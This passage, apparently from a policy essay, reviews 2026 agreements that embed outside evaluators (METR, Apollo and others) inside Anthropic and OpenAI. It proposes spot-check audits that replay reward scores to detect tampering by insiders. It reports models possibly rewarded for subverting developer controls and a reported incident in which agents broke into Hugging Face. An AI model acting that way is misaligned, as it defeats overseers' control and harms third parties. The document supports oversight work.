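Audits are useful against insiders like these mainly because they can stop the attack. If the developer withholds the model after a mismatch, an insider whose attack is detected gains nothing. Someone with nothing to lose might still try, but would succeed only 5% of the time at a 95% detection rate. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programs to detect insider threats, which would also help investigators identify the person responsible.

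### Evaluators who already work inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff members office space, company computers and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

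These terms would suit a spot check fairly well, but their exceptions could prevent some checks. If training prompts include customers' conversations, METR might be unable to replay those episodes. It might also be unable to repeat a weight update, which would probably require details of the model's architecture. An audit statement would have to list both as gaps.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The concern with Accenture, a consulting firm, is its financial ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with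 the companies they assess.

Of the four agreements OpenAI announced with outside organizations in November 2026, the one with Apollo is closest in subject to a reward audit. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months inside the company, and one of their questions is whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will receive relevant code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including rewards and the available reasoning. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavorable. In a spot check, the developer would have to raise any such objection before the draw. Otherwise, an insider could use the objection to withhold a sampled record that had been altered.

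Apollo can publish its own conclusions, with some limits, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi newsletter. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

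METR's separate terms, which thezvi also quotes, give it access to checkpoints, training episodes and monitoring records so it can look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's own proposal. Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, and Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests.

Critics say these arrangements fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet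 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

No published agreement appears to cover replaying reward scores. Apollo's access to rewards and METR's access to training episodes are the closest, but reading a recorded score doesn't show whether the declared grader produced it. Apollo would also need to know this to determine what training rewarded. If someone altered the scores after grading and the log holds the original ones, Apollo would be studying incentives the model wasn't trained on.

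A replay could be part of the outside assessments of training runs that Apollo Research and others have proposed. The least intrusive assessments would test intermediate checkpoints. More thorough ones would examine training data, episodes and reward signals, or review how the developer responded to warning signs during the run. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer and report publicly on the results. A suitable claim would be "Fewer than 0.1% of reward scores differ from what the declared grader gives", because a random sample can test it.

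A spot check would also take little of an evaluator's limited time on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In a spot check, one machine could replay 30,000 scores in about two days, and evaluators would need their own judgment mainly for scores that didn't match.

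To add a spot check to the existing agreements, the companies would have to declare their graders before training, send the evaluators a root after each step, and let them run the graders on a machine they control. The evaluators would also need the right to publish how many records they requested, how many they received and how many matched.
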